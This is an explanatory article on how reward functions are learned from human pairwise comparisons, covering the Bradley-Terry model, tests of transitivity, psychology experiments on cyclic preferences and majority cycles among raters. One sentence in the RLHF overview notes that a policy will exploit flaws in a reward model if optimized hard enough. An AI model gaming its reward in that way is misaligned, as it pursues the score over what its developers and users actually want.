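# Intransitive and Revised Human Judgments in Reward Learning

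## How is a reward function learned from human comparisons, and what does that assume?

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which developers estimate a goal from human judgments instead of writing it as a formula. Nobody knows how to write a formula for a helpful answer or a tactful email, but most people can say which of two answers is better. Developers collect many such comparisons, use them to fit a function that assigns a numerical score to every possible output, and train a model to produce outputs that score highly. The score is called the reward, and the function is called the reward function.

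This procedure relies on the comparisons being consistent with one another. Psychologists have documented people who prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and people who answer the same question differently some months later. How much either inconsistency matters depends on how the procedure uses each comparison.

### From a comparison to a trained model

The modern form of the method comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). The researchers showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which clip they preferred. Contractors took three to five seconds per pair on average. They could also call the clips equally good, which counted as half a vote for each, or say that they could not compare them, in which case the researchers left the pair out of the database. About an hour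 of this work was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a movement for which the researchers had no ready formula.

Developers of language models use the same idea under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) illustrates it with a comparison from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgments of chatbot answers. Models were asked who the South African president is. One answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the rater (the person comparing the outputs) preferred that answer. The prompt, the winning response and the losing response go into the training data.

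Before collecting comparisons, developers usually fine-tune the language model on good example answers so that its responses are worth comparing. They then train a reward model on the comparisons. This is typically a second language model whose final layer, which predicts the next word, is replaced with one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts the reward model until preferred responses tend to score higher than rejected ones. In the last stage, the language model that people will eventually use, called the policy, writes responses to new prompts. The reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the policy close to where it started, because a reward model has flaws that the policy will exploit if it is optimized hard enough. The reward model replaces the raters in this stage, so any distortion in how it fits their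 comparisons carries over directly to the policy.

Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It still makes the assumptions discussed below because, as Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, it keeps the same statistical model of how people choose.

Human comparisons are still part of training in 2026. Anthropic writes in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that workers on data platforms help improve its models through "preference selection" and safety testing. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, describes six-week contracts with data vendors, with a small contract costing around $500,000, and says that the balance of human and AI judgments behind the latest models is unknown. He also shows a screenshot of ChatGPT asking him to choose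 between two answers. Teams with smaller budgets often use AI judges or somebody else's reward model. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, takes 75,815 prompts from a public set of human comparisons but does not use the human verdicts in its reinforcement learning, where an existing open reward model supplies every score. In mathematics, an automatic check of the answer can replace the human rater.

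### The Bradley-Terry model

The formula that links scores to choices is much older than language models. According to Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, Ernst Zermelo published it in 1928 for rating chess players, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952. Give each response a score r. Then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

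Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring option a 73% chance, a gap of 2 gives it 88%, and a gap of 5 gives it more than 99%. Christiano and colleagues note that this is similar to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' points predicts how often one will beat the other.

Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice one adds up logarithms, and the quantity to maximise is the log-likelihood:

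L = Σ log [ 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_winner − r_loser))) ]

with one term for each recorded comparison. Suppose raters compare A and B ten times and A wins eight. If both responses have the same score, every choice had a probability of one half and L is −6.93. A gap of 3 in A's favour does a little better, at −6.49, but it implies that A should win 95% of the time, which makes B's two wins very surprising. The best gap is 1.39. It implies exactly an 80% chance for A, and L rises to −5.00.

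Scores of 1.39 and 0 would produce that gap, and so would 101.39 and 100. As Liu and colleagues stress, comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so a reward of 7 means nothing without the rewards for other responses to the same prompt. Lambert notes that raters often mark how strongly they prefer a response on a five- or eight-point scale, and that developers commonly discard this detail before training by reducing the mark to a win or loss.

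A real reward model is a neural network that computes a score from the response's text, rather than storing a separate adjustable score for each response. Training on one comparison therefore also changes the scores of responses that nobody has compared. This makes the method practical, but a misfit on some pairs can also affect others.

### Why the formula leaves no room for a cycle

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it fails to happen. Under Bradley-Terry, the logarithm of the odds that A beats B is simply r_A − r_B. Add a third response, C, and the middle term cancels:

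(r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) = r_A − r_C

Log-odds therefore add along a chain of comparisons. Hamilton and colleagues recount that Good derived the whole model from this property in 1955.

If A beats B 80% of the time (odds of 4 to 1) and B beats C 70% of the time (7 to 3), then the odds of A beating C must be 28 to 3, or 90.3%, even if nobody compares A and C directly. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) gives the general formula, in which any two of the three probabilities determine the third. If raters chose A over C only 60% of the time, no set of scores could reproduce all three figures.

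Scores cannot represent a cycle in which A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A. The cycle would require r_A − r_B, r_B − r_C and r_C − r_A all to be positive, but they always sum to zero. Fitting the model to cyclic data still produces scores.

The formula rules out cycles in the underlying probabilities, but not in the recorded choices. If a rater makes each comparison once, independently, with the same probabilities of 80%, 70% and 90.3%, the chance of recording A over B, B over C and C over A is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.097, or 5.4%. The chance of the opposite cycle is also 5.4%, and the two chances are equal for any scores. So about one such triple in nine will be circular even if the model is exactly right. The number of circular triples in a dataset is therefore weak evidence of anything by itself. A persistent surplus of cycles in one direction over the other would be much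 better evidence against the model.

Statisticians can treat noisy choices as orderly under weaker conditions than the Bradley-Terry formula. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) defines three such conditions, which all apply when A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time.

- Weak stochastic transitivity: A beats C at least half the time.
- Moderate stochastic transitivity: A beats C at least as often as the smaller of the two other figures.
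- Strong stochastic transitivity: A beats C at least as often as the larger of them.

If A is preferred to B 80% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, the thresholds for A against C are 50% under weak stochastic transitivity, 70% under moderate and 80% under strong. Bradley-Terry implies all three conditions, because the reward gap between A and C is the sum of the gaps from A to B and from B to C. Neither of those gaps is negative, so the sum is at least as large as either. Bradley-Terry is also stricter than the strong condition, since a figure of 85% would satisfy that condition but contradict the formula, which gives exactly 90.3%.

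*The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) shows that weak stochastic transitivity is the weakest condition under which a single ranking, possibly with ties, agrees with the usual winner of every pair. An experiment that refutes only strong stochastic transitivity is evidence against Bradley-Terry, but the people in it may still have such a ranking. To show that they don't, the experiment has to refute weak stochastic transitivity.

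### Two assumptions, and the noise they allow

The formula assumes that every response has a place on one scale. According to Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, this requires preferences to be complete, so that any two responses can be ranked against each other, and transitive, so that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The 2017 experiments achieved completeness partly by not training the reward model on pairs that contractors found incomparable.

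The formula also assumes that a rater's judgment is stable. It has no term for the date, the wording of the question or the order in which the responses appeared, so it treats a rater's Monday and Friday answers to the same comparison as two draws from the same probability distribution. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, list stable attitudes among the conditions under which rater data measure what developers want. They think many tasks plausibly meet this condition, especially when one response is clearly better. They are more doubtful about questions of value, where a rater may have only a constructed preference, which is formed while answering and based on whatever the question makes salient.

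Neither assumption requires people to give consistent answers. Zeng and colleagues derive the Bradley-Terry formula from a hypothetical rater who has a fixed score for every response but perceives each score with some random error. The rater picks whichever response seems better at that moment. The errors must follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution. Although this rater's scores never change, two independent answers on a pair that splits 80 to 20 will disagree 32% of the time, since 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. Contradictory answers on a close pair therefore don't show that a rater's preferences are unstable.

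The disturbance matters less as the gap between two scores widens, so the plain formula predicts almost no mistakes on easy pairs, but people do make them. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the contractor answers at random, which means even a much worse clip is still chosen 5% of the time. With this adjustment, log-odds no longer add up exactly, but all clips are still scored on one scale, so cycles in the underlying probabilities remain impossible.

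### Four things that look alike in a dataset

An 80 to 20 split in favor of A may come from one rater who wavers, or from ten who never waver, eight of whom prefer A and two B. The fitted reward gap is 1.39 in both cases. Contradictory data are ambiguous in the same way, with at least four possible causes.

A single person's preferences can form a cycle. Suppose a renter is comparing three flats: one at £900 a month with a 50-minute commute, one at £960 with 40 minutes, and one at £1,020 with 30. She doesn't worry about a £60 difference in rent, so she prefers the second flat to the first and the third to the second. But the third is £120 more than the first, which does worry her, so she prefers the first to the third. If asked again next week, she may well make the same three choices. Cattelan describes the general mechanism, in which options have several aspects and different aspects prevail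 in different comparisons.

A group's majority preferences can form a cycle even when each person's preferences are consistent, which is known as the Condorcet paradox. Suppose three friends are choosing dinner. Ana ranks Thai first, then pizza, then curry. Ben ranks pizza first, then curry, then Thai. Cleo ranks curry first, then Thai, then pizza. If they vote on two options at a time, Thai beats pizza, pizza beats curry, and curry beats Thai, each by two votes to one.

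A man who wants decaf makes a random slip if he picks up ordinary coffee because the packets look alike. His preference hasn't changed, but his receipt doesn't reflect it. The error rate is the probability that a recorded choice differs from the preference the rater holds at that moment.

People also change their minds. A couple choose grey paint over blue from a colour card, see the grey on the wall the next morning, and now want the blue. Both choices correctly reported what they preferred at the time. A later judgment is a revision if the person making it knows of the earlier one or has learned something new. In a blind repeat, by contrast, a rater sees the same pair again without being reminded of the first answer.

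Telling these cases apart requires more information than the comparisons themselves. Knowing who made each choice distinguishes the renter from the three friends, provided that each person judged all three pairs. Repeating pairs without telling the rater helps identify slips, because a slip will seldom recur on the same pair, while the renter's circle will. A change of mind is harder to establish because a single reversed answer looks just like a slip, and only further answers can show that the new preference has lasted. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore say that any check of consistency over time requires repeating items across sessions. The data used in the standard likelihood contain only a prompt, a winner and a loser, so they don't show who the rater was, when the choice was made or whether it was a second answer.

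## How often do one person's preferences really form a cycle?

Most people show no real cycles, even in experiments designed to provoke them, but a minority do. Estimates of how common real cycles are range from 3% of the preference patterns in one experiment to nearly 30% in another. Real cycles are hard to count partly because people with transitive preferences also produce many cycles when they answer carelessly.

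### Counting cycles

Suppose a rater judges every pair among n responses. Any three of the responses then either fall into an order or form a cycle, which statisticians call a circular triad. There is a shortcut for counting them. In an ordered triple, exactly one response beats the other two, so a response with s wins is at the top of s(s − 1)/2 ordered triples. Subtracting all of these from the total number of triples leaves the circular ones:

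T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ s(s − 1)/2

If a rater compares every pair of five summaries, and the summaries win 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 comparisons, the first summary beats both others in six of the 10 triples. The second and third each do so in one triple, and the last two in none. The remaining two triples are circular triads.

Kendall and Babington Smith turned this count into a score for judges, the coefficient of consistency:

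ζ = 1 − T / T_max

Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, give the largest possible count, T_max, as n(n² − 1)/24 when n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 when n is even. For five summaries, T_max is 5, so the rater above scores 0.6 on a scale from 0 (as many cycles as possible) to 1 (no cycles).

The ζ expected from random answers depends on the number of responses. The three comparisons among three responses have eight possible outcomes, two of which are circular, so a rater who flips a coin produces a cycle a quarter of the time. That rater's average ζ is 0.75 with three responses, 0.5 with five, and 0.25 with ten. An average ζ of 0.6 is therefore below chance for three responses but well above it for ten. The share of circular triples is easier to interpret, because coin-flipping gives an average of 25% whatever the number of responses.

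### How many cycles come from error alone

People sometimes contradict themselves when asked the same question twice, and how often they do so can be used to estimate their error rate. In *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) assume that a person's true preference on a pair stays the same between the two presentations, and that each answer independently differs from it with probability e. The two answers differ when exactly one of them is an error, which happens with probability 2e(1 − e). If 20% of repeated answers differ, e is 0.113.

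The same assumptions also give a benchmark for cycles, by a short calculation. Take a person who truly prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, and suppose that e is the same for all three pairs. There are two ways to record a cycle:

- The answers on A–B and B–C are right and the answer on A–C is wrong, with probability (1 − e)²e.
- The answers on A–B and B–C are wrong and the answer on A–C is right, with probability e²(1 − e).

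The sum is e(1 − e), which is half the reversal rate. Someone who reverses 20% of their answers will therefore produce a cycle in about 10% of triples, even if none of their preferences are cyclic. If e is one half, the formula gives 25%, the same as for someone who flips a coin.

Unequal error rates can change this benchmark a lot, and the pair that matters most is A–C, the best against the worst. It is often the easiest pair, which makes cycles rarer. In the earlier Bradley-Terry example, with win rates of 80%, 70% and 90.3%, the average reversal rate is 30.5%, but only 11% of triples are circular, rather than the 15% expected with equal error rates. Cycles become much more common if A–C is unusually hard. With error rates of 10% on A–B and B–C and 30% on A–C, an entirely transitive person records a cycle 25% of the time, as often as someone choosing at random. Researchers therefore need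 a separate error rate for each pair.

Error can also produce more cycles in one direction than the other. With e at 0.113 throughout, the first kind of cycle appears in 8.9% of triples and the second in 1.1%. A lasting surplus of one kind is therefore evidence against Bradley-Terry, but not against transitive preferences. Several economists had treated such a surplus as proof of real cycles until Sopher and Gigliotti pointed out in 1993 that errors could produce it.

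Real cycles also have little effect on raw counts when they are rare. At the same error rate, a truly circular preference shows up as a cycle in a person's answers about 70% of the time. If 3% of triples were truly circular, the recorded share of cycles would rise only from 10% to about 12%.

### Tversky's gambles

The modern dispute began in 1969 with an experiment by the psychologist Amos Tversky. He offered people pairs drawn from five gambles, each with a chance of winning a prize and otherwise nothing:

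| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 29% | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| B | 33% | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| C | 38% | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| D | 42% | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| E | 46% | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Tversky suspected that people choose the bigger prize when the chances of winning are close, and the better chance when the difference is large enough to notice. Someone who ignores differences below 10 percentage points will choose A over C and C over E, but will choose E over A because E's chance of winning is 17 points higher. This rule is called a lexicographic semiorder, and it works like the renter's choice among three flats.

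Tversky screened about twenty volunteers and kept the eight who looked most prone to cycles. Each chose between the gambles in all ten pairs twenty times, with other questions in between. For nearly all of them, the majority choices among at least one set of three gambles formed a cycle, which violates weak stochastic transitivity.

Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed the data in 1985 with a more suitable statistical test and found that only one of the violations was significant. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argue in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011) that even a significant violation of weak stochastic transitivity doesn't show that a person ever had a cyclic preference, because the person may want different things at different times.

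Their example is a professor who always meets her student at whichever of two places is closer. On Mondays she teaches near the alumni centre, on Wednesdays near the library and on Fridays near the coffee shop. Over a term she chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two thirds of the time. On any one day she ranks the places by distance, with no cycle. The cycle appears only when the student combines the choices from different days, just as it appeared when the three friends added up their votes on dinner.

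Regenwetter and colleagues therefore test a different condition, the triangle inequality:

1 ≤ P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2

Any transitive ranking agrees with one or two of these three preferences. If a person switches among transitive rankings, the rates at which they choose according to each preference must therefore add up to between 1 and 2. The professor's three figures add up to exactly 2, so she passes this test. Someone who chose A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and C over A 30% of the time would fail, with a total of 2.1.

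Six of Tversky's eight people fell outside the limits, but only one did so by a statistically significant margin. Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students. Each student made 818 choices, covering an updated version of Tversky's gambles, a second set of cash gambles with equal average payoffs, and a set with gift certificates as prizes. One student failed the test significantly on both cash sets, and nobody failed it on the gift certificates. That makes two failures in 54 tests, about what chance would produce at a 5% threshold. In simulations, the test detected 77% of randomly chosen departures from the model, so it wasn't especially weak.

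Circular triads can be misleading, as their raw counts show. Across the 18 students, cycles made up about 11% of triples in each cash set and under 3% in the gift-certificate set. One student produced 49 cycles out of 200 possible in the second cash set, almost exactly the rate expected from coin flipping, but still satisfied the triangle inequality perfectly. The student who failed the test had only 29 cycles in the first cash set.

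### The true-and-error model

The psychologist Michael Birnbaum thinks the triangle inequality can fail people who are transitive and pass people who aren't. The person who fails with a total of 2.1 might be transitive. *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (Birnbaum, 2021) gives the example of someone who always prefers A to B to C but chooses wrongly 10% of the time between A and B, 10% between B and C, and 30% between A and C, which produces that total. Regenwetter and colleagues' model allows preferences to vary but doesn't include errors, so it can't account for this person.

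The tests can also miss real cycles. A person might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A a third of the time, have the reverse cycle another third, and rank the options A, B, C the rest of the time. This person would choose A over B two thirds of the time, B over C two thirds of the time, and C over A one third of the time. These proportions add up to 1.67 and pass both the triangle inequality and weak stochastic transitivity, even though the person's preferences are cyclic two thirds of the time. Both tests use only the proportions for each pair, which don't show which answers occurred together.

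Birnbaum's alternative, the true-and-error model, keeps the answers together and uses repeats to measure error. It works as follows:

1. In one short session, the researcher presents each of the three pairs twice, with other questions in between and the positions of the options swapped.
2. The model treats any contradiction between the two answers as error, which gives an error rate for each pair. True preferences may change between sessions, but not within one.
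3. Three preferences can combine in eight ways, six transitive and two cyclic. The model assigns each combination an unknown probability.
4. Two rounds of three answers can come out in 64 ways. The model predicts how often each should occur, and a computer searches for the probabilities and error rates that fit the observed counts best.
5. The researcher fits the model again with both cyclic combinations set to zero. If the fit becomes significantly worse, transitive preferences plus error can't explain the data.

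The model calculates the chance of recording A over B, B over C and C over A in both rounds by adding the probability of that record under each of the eight possible true patterns, weighted by how common each pattern is. If the person really has this cycle, all six answers must be correct, which has probability (1 − e₁)²(1 − e₂)²(1 − e₃)². If the true order is A, B, C, the person must get the first two pairs right twice and the third pair wrong twice, which has probability (1 − e₁)²(1 − e₂)²e₃².

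Asking about each pair twice separates real cycles from errors much better than asking once. With an error rate of 0.113 on every pair, a person with a real cycle records it in a single round 70% of the time, while a transitive person records a cycle 10% of the time. Over two rounds, the person with a real cycle records it both times about 49% of the time, while a transitive person records the same cycle twice only 0.8% of the time.

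The method still depends on errors being independent. If a rater misreads a gamble and remembers the wrong number the second time, the mistake will look like a true preference. A real change in preference within a session would also count as error, although Birnbaum reports simulations in which the test for cycles usually gave the right answer despite such changes.

Birnbaum and Gutierrez applied an early version to Tversky's gambles, with hundreds of participants and no screening. Very few people repeated a cycle. Slightly more did so when pie charts replaced the numerical probabilities, but they were still a small minority.

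### Three attempts with the same gambles

In 2018, Butler and Pogrebna designed new gambles that seemed more likely to produce cycles. Each gamble has three equally likely prizes. In one of their eleven triples, X pays £15, £15 or £3, Y always pays £10, and Z pays £27, £5 or £5. If the gambles are played separately, X pays more than Y two times out of three, Y pays more than Z two times out of three, and Z pays more than X five times out of nine. Anyone who always picks the gamble more likely to pay more will therefore choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X.

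A hundred people answered every pair twice. In *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, Birnbaum (2020) estimates that, averaged over the eleven triples, 11% of true preference patterns were cycles in the predicted direction and 18% were cycles in the opposite direction. The opposite direction is more consistent with regret theory, in which people give extra weight to large differences between what they would win and what they would miss. The number of triples with convincing evidence depends on the standard. Birnbaum names three in the abstract, finds eight using significance tests, and counts four in his later paper.

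The triple above gave the most striking result. Twenty-six people recorded the unpredicted cycle both times, and nobody recorded the predicted one both times. The model estimates the true share of the unpredicted cycle at 51%, but it fits this triple badly. Between the two rounds, participants had to rank the three gambles, which rules out a cycle. Afterwards, 33 people abandoned the unpredicted cycle and only 13 adopted it. Random error should produce about as many switches in each direction, so some participants may have changed their minds.

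Birnbaum then gave the four triples with the most cycles to students who answered each pair 60 times, twice in each of 30 short sessions. He excluded two people who seemed to answer at random. Of the remaining 22, seven had statistically significant cycles in at least one triple for at least part of the time, and cycles made up about 14% of all estimated true patterns.

These seven people showed different patterns. Birnbaum estimates that one had a cyclic preference 95% of the time, and this person accounts for nearly a third of the 14%. Another followed a cycle in two triples and a consistent order in the other two. A third began with mostly transitive answers, then settled into the same cycle on all four triples for the last eight sessions. The third person would have passed the triangle inequality on every triple. On the first triple, the three proportions were 45%, 100% and 33%, which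 add up to 1.78.

In a later, larger experiment, 260 undergraduates answered questions about the same four triples in only two blocks. Among the 220 who were reasonably consistent, the estimate fell to about 3%, roughly 1% in the direction Butler and Pogrebna had predicted and 2% in the other. Eight people's most common pattern was a cycle. The 40 less consistent people made many more errors but showed no sign of real cycles. Allowing each pair two error rates, one for each direction of mistake, made almost no difference.

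The same four triples have therefore produced estimates of 44%, 14% and 3%. The first is probably too high, since these triples had the most cycles in that dataset and some would have ranked that high by luck. The second rests on 22 people, a few of whom contributed most of the cycles, and comes from a much longer experiment in which habits had time to form. The third comes from ten times as many people and is the best estimate for a short session, but it is not zero. If people had a 10% chance of error on each pair and all shared the same transitive order, only one or two in 220 would repeat a cycle within a block. The actual number was higher for every triple in both blocks.

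### Evidence from response times

*Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2023) uses a different kind of evidence, the time each choice takes. People decide faster when they strongly prefer one option and slower when the two are close. Decision times can therefore be used to find a person's underlying preference without assuming that errors are symmetrical.

Suppose somebody chooses A over B in 12 of 20 trials. The majority favours A, but it may consist of hesitant answers, while some of the eight choices of B were quick and decisive. The method therefore counts how many times the person had chosen each option within one second, within two seconds, and so on. It attributes a preference for A only if A is at least level with B at every time limit. In symbols, for every time t,

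P(B) × F_B(t) ≤ P(A) × F_A(t)

where P is the share of trials in which the person chose an option and F is the fraction of those choices completed by time t. If this holds, strong momentary pulls towards A are at least as frequent as equally strong pulls towards B. The average pull must then favour A, or at worst be neutral, whatever the shape of the noise. The argument does assume that the noise averages out to zero and that equally strong pulls take equally long to act on.

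The researchers applied this to two existing experiments with gambles. In one, 60 people answered each pair 12 times in each of four conditions. In the other, 30 people answered each pair 20 times in a brain scanner. The researchers then examined loops, which are closed chains of pairs linking three or more gambles, whether or not the preferences along them formed a cycle. The method could determine every preference in 21% of the loops in the first experiment and 54% in the second. Averaged across people, 19% of those loops were real cycles in the first experiment and 14% in the second.

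These two percentages are shares of the loops in which every preference could be determined, including the transitive ones. They are not shares of people or of all triples. They are also not the share of apparent cycles that are real, which happens to be 19% in the first experiment too but is 40% in the second. As a share of all loops, the confirmed cycles come to very roughly 4% in the first experiment and 6% to 8% in the second. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues regard the confirmed cycles as a lower bound, since some of the undetermined loops may also be cyclic.

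I would not treat it as a firm lower bound.

The mathematical result applies to exact distributions of response times, but the researchers had to estimate these from 12 or 20 answers per pair, so some of the confirmed cycles may be due to chance. Other methods also give different results for the same people. One reanalysis of the scanner experiment found that models with cyclic preferences best described 7 of the 30 participants, while another found that such a model fitted 14 of them well.

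### Which options invite cycles

The most common cycles in both experiments involved chains of small trade-offs. In the first, many people preferred a 10/24 chance of $21.62 to a 9/24 chance of $22.89, giving up $1.27 for a slightly better chance of winning. They also preferred an 11/24 chance of $20.35 to the 10/24 chance of $21.62, giving up another $1.27. But when they compared the 9/24 and 11/24 gambles directly, they preferred the larger prize. Where the method could determine all three preferences, 58% of cases followed this cycle. The ten most frequent cycles all came from the gambles whose prizes differed by $1.27 per step, and none from a second set with steps of $3.13 to $4.96.

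This pattern makes sense if people compare options one attribute at a time. Someone who forms an overall opinion of each option before comparing them will be transitive, apart from errors. But if they compare the prizes and the chances separately and then weigh the differences, their preferences may form a cycle, because the weight of a difference can depend on its size. Options with several attributes create more opportunities for cycles. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite studies that found frequent cycles in choices among sound systems, flights and software packages, but weaker evidence for medical treatments. In an experiment by Müller-Trede and colleagues that deliberately used unfamiliar attributes or left information out, 5 of 22 people had significant cycles under the true-and-error model.

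Comparing two chatbot answers side by side could encourage the same habit. One answer may be more accurate, another clearer and a third shorter, and a rater may attend to a different quality in each pair. We should therefore expect some cycles, but we can't estimate how many from the gambling experiments. Researchers chose those gambles because a particular theory predicted cycles, and often kept the triples that had produced the most. Raters of model responses see whatever the models write. Many pairs will contain one plainly better answer, which should make cycles rarer, but long answers differ in more ways than two gambles do, which could make cycles more common.

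The experiments may also have created some of the preferences they measured. Birnbaum included a few questions in which one option was at least as good as the other whatever the outcome, such as a gamble paying $10, $9 or $8 against a sure $8. Two participants chose the sure $8 every time, although they were 99% consistent in the rest of the experiment. Birnbaum suspects that a long series of choices between safe and risky gambles had taught them to pick the safe one without looking further, and that some of the cycles may be constructed preferences of the same kind. A rater who makes hundreds of similar comparisons could also pick up habits, though not necessarily the same ones.

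None of these experiments asked people to compare pieces of writing, and Pokharel and colleagues counted circular triads in the judgments of AI models. To measure cycles directly in human raters, a study would need the same person to judge all three pairs among three responses twice in one session, without a reminder of the earlier answers. If that person reversed 20% of the repeated judgments, error alone would make about 10% of triples circular in each round, but fewer than 1% would show the same cycle in both.

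## When do pooled judgments form cycles that no rater holds?

Reward models usually learn from the pooled choices of many raters, and these can form a cycle even when each rater's own choices are transitive. This happens when raters disagree in a particular pattern, or when so few of them vote on each pair that chance produces the pattern. In human rankings of images, sushi and films, panels of five produce a majority cycle in roughly 6% to 15% of sets of four items, compared with 21% for random rankings.

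### Three raters and three answers

Suppose three raters each have a consistent ranking of answers A, B and C, and vote on every pair:

| Rater's ranking | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Majority | A (2/3) | B (2/3) | C (2/3) |

This is the Condorcet paradox, which the three friends ran into when choosing dinner. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) takes the same case, writes each ranking as a grid of wins (+1) and losses (−1), and averages the three grids. In the averaged grid, each answer beats the next one in the cycle by 1/3.

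Adding raters doesn't necessarily remove a cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) describes a population in which a third of people hold each of three rankings and the majority preferences form a cycle. A larger sample from that population would only measure the cycle more precisely. No set of scores can agree with all three majorities, whatever formula links scores to choices.

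If every rater is transitive, the three majorities in a cycle cannot all exceed two thirds, because the triangle inequality limits the sum of the three shares to 2. So if the same raters judged all three pairs and produced a cycle with majorities of 75% each, some of them must have given circular answers themselves.

That check fails when different raters judge different pairs, which can itself create cycles. Suppose 80% of raters rank the answers A, B, C and 20% rank them C, B, A. If a developer picks a rater at random for each pair, the three recorded choices form a cycle 16% of the time, even though no rater makes an error. The training part of HPSv2, a set of human comparisons of AI-generated images, has only one rater per comparison, according to *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026).

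### One rater with three criteria

A single rater can reproduce the paradox by treating qualities as if they were voters. *ELSPR* (2025), a study of AI judges, describes an answer that is the most rigorous of three, moderately vivid and the least rich. Suppose the other two answers have the same strengths in a different arrangement:

| Answer | Rigour | Vividness | Richness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
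| B | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| C | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |

A rater who picks whichever answer is better on more qualities prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A rater who judges each pair only on the quality where the difference is most noticeable forms the same cycle if that quality is rigour for A and B, richness for B and C, and vividness for C and A.

Once a developer removes the raters' names, this person's answers look just like the votes of three people who disagree. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes how its developers curated data for a reward model, lists three common sources of cycles: conflicting groups of raters, near-ties between answers that differ mainly in style, and subjective tasks with several defensible best answers.

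### The more responses, the likelier a cycle

Liu, Long and colleagues ask how likely a majority cycle is when m raters each rank n responses to a prompt. They begin with an assumption called impartial culture, under which every rater independently draws a ranking at random and all possible rankings are equally likely. With at least three raters and three responses,

P(at least one majority cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁ exp(−c₂n)

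where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The chance of avoiding a cycle therefore shrinks exponentially as the number of responses grows.

Under impartial culture, where each rater is equally likely to hold any ranking, majority cycles become more likely as the number of responses grows. Three raters can rank three responses in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations, of which 12, or 5.6%, produce a majority cycle. Thirty responses form ten separate groups of three. These groups are independent, so the chance that none of them contains a cycle is (17/18)¹⁰, or 56%. With 300 responses and 100 groups, it is 0.3%. The true chance of having no cycle anywhere is lower still, because this calculation ignores every triple that spans two or more groups.

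The theorem concerns whether at least one cycle exists, not how common cycles are. With three raters under impartial culture, 5.6% of triples are expected to be cyclic, however many responses there are. The cycle may also be among responses that don't matter much. In an example from Liu, Long and colleagues, three of four responses form a cycle, but the fourth beats them by 53%, 52% and 51%. If a model always gave the fourth response, a majority would prefer its answer to any alternative.

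Such an unbeaten response also becomes rare, but much more slowly. For three raters, the chance that one exists falls roughly as 1/√n, and for large panels the rate of decline approaches 1/n.

### Why real raters should form fewer cycles

Impartial culture assumes that a rater is as likely to rank a fluent, correct answer last as first, and that each rater's ranking is independent of the others'. Real raters mostly agree that a rude or plainly false answer is bad. If every rater ranks such an answer last, it loses every pairwise vote and can't be part of a cycle.

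Liu, Long and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to the Luce model, which allows some responses to be better than others. Each response has a positive weight. A rater picks a favourite with probability proportional to its weight, then picks the next favourite from the remaining responses in the same way, until all are ranked. Suppose A and B each have weight 10 and C has weight 1. Each rater then puts C last 87% of the time, and the chance that three raters form a majority cycle falls to 0.5%, from 5.6% when the weights are equal.

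The probability of a cycle still approaches 1 as responses are added if all the weights stay between two fixed positive bounds. But the constants now depend on those bounds and on the number of raters, so it may take far more responses for the probability to get close to 1.

The Luce model also has a property that weakens the conclusion for reward learning. The chance that a randomly drawn rater ranks A above B is

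λ_A / (λ_A + λ_B)

where λ is a response's weight. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a score of log λ. Averaged over the whole population, preferences under the Luce model therefore contain no cycles at all. The cycles in the theorem appear because a panel of fixed size is a small sample, whose majority on a close pair can easily differ from the population's. Liu, Long and colleagues conclude that models trained with RLHF will fail to represent human preferences effectively. Under their own assumptions, that is true of the panel's majority votes, but a reward model could represent the population's average preferences perfectly.

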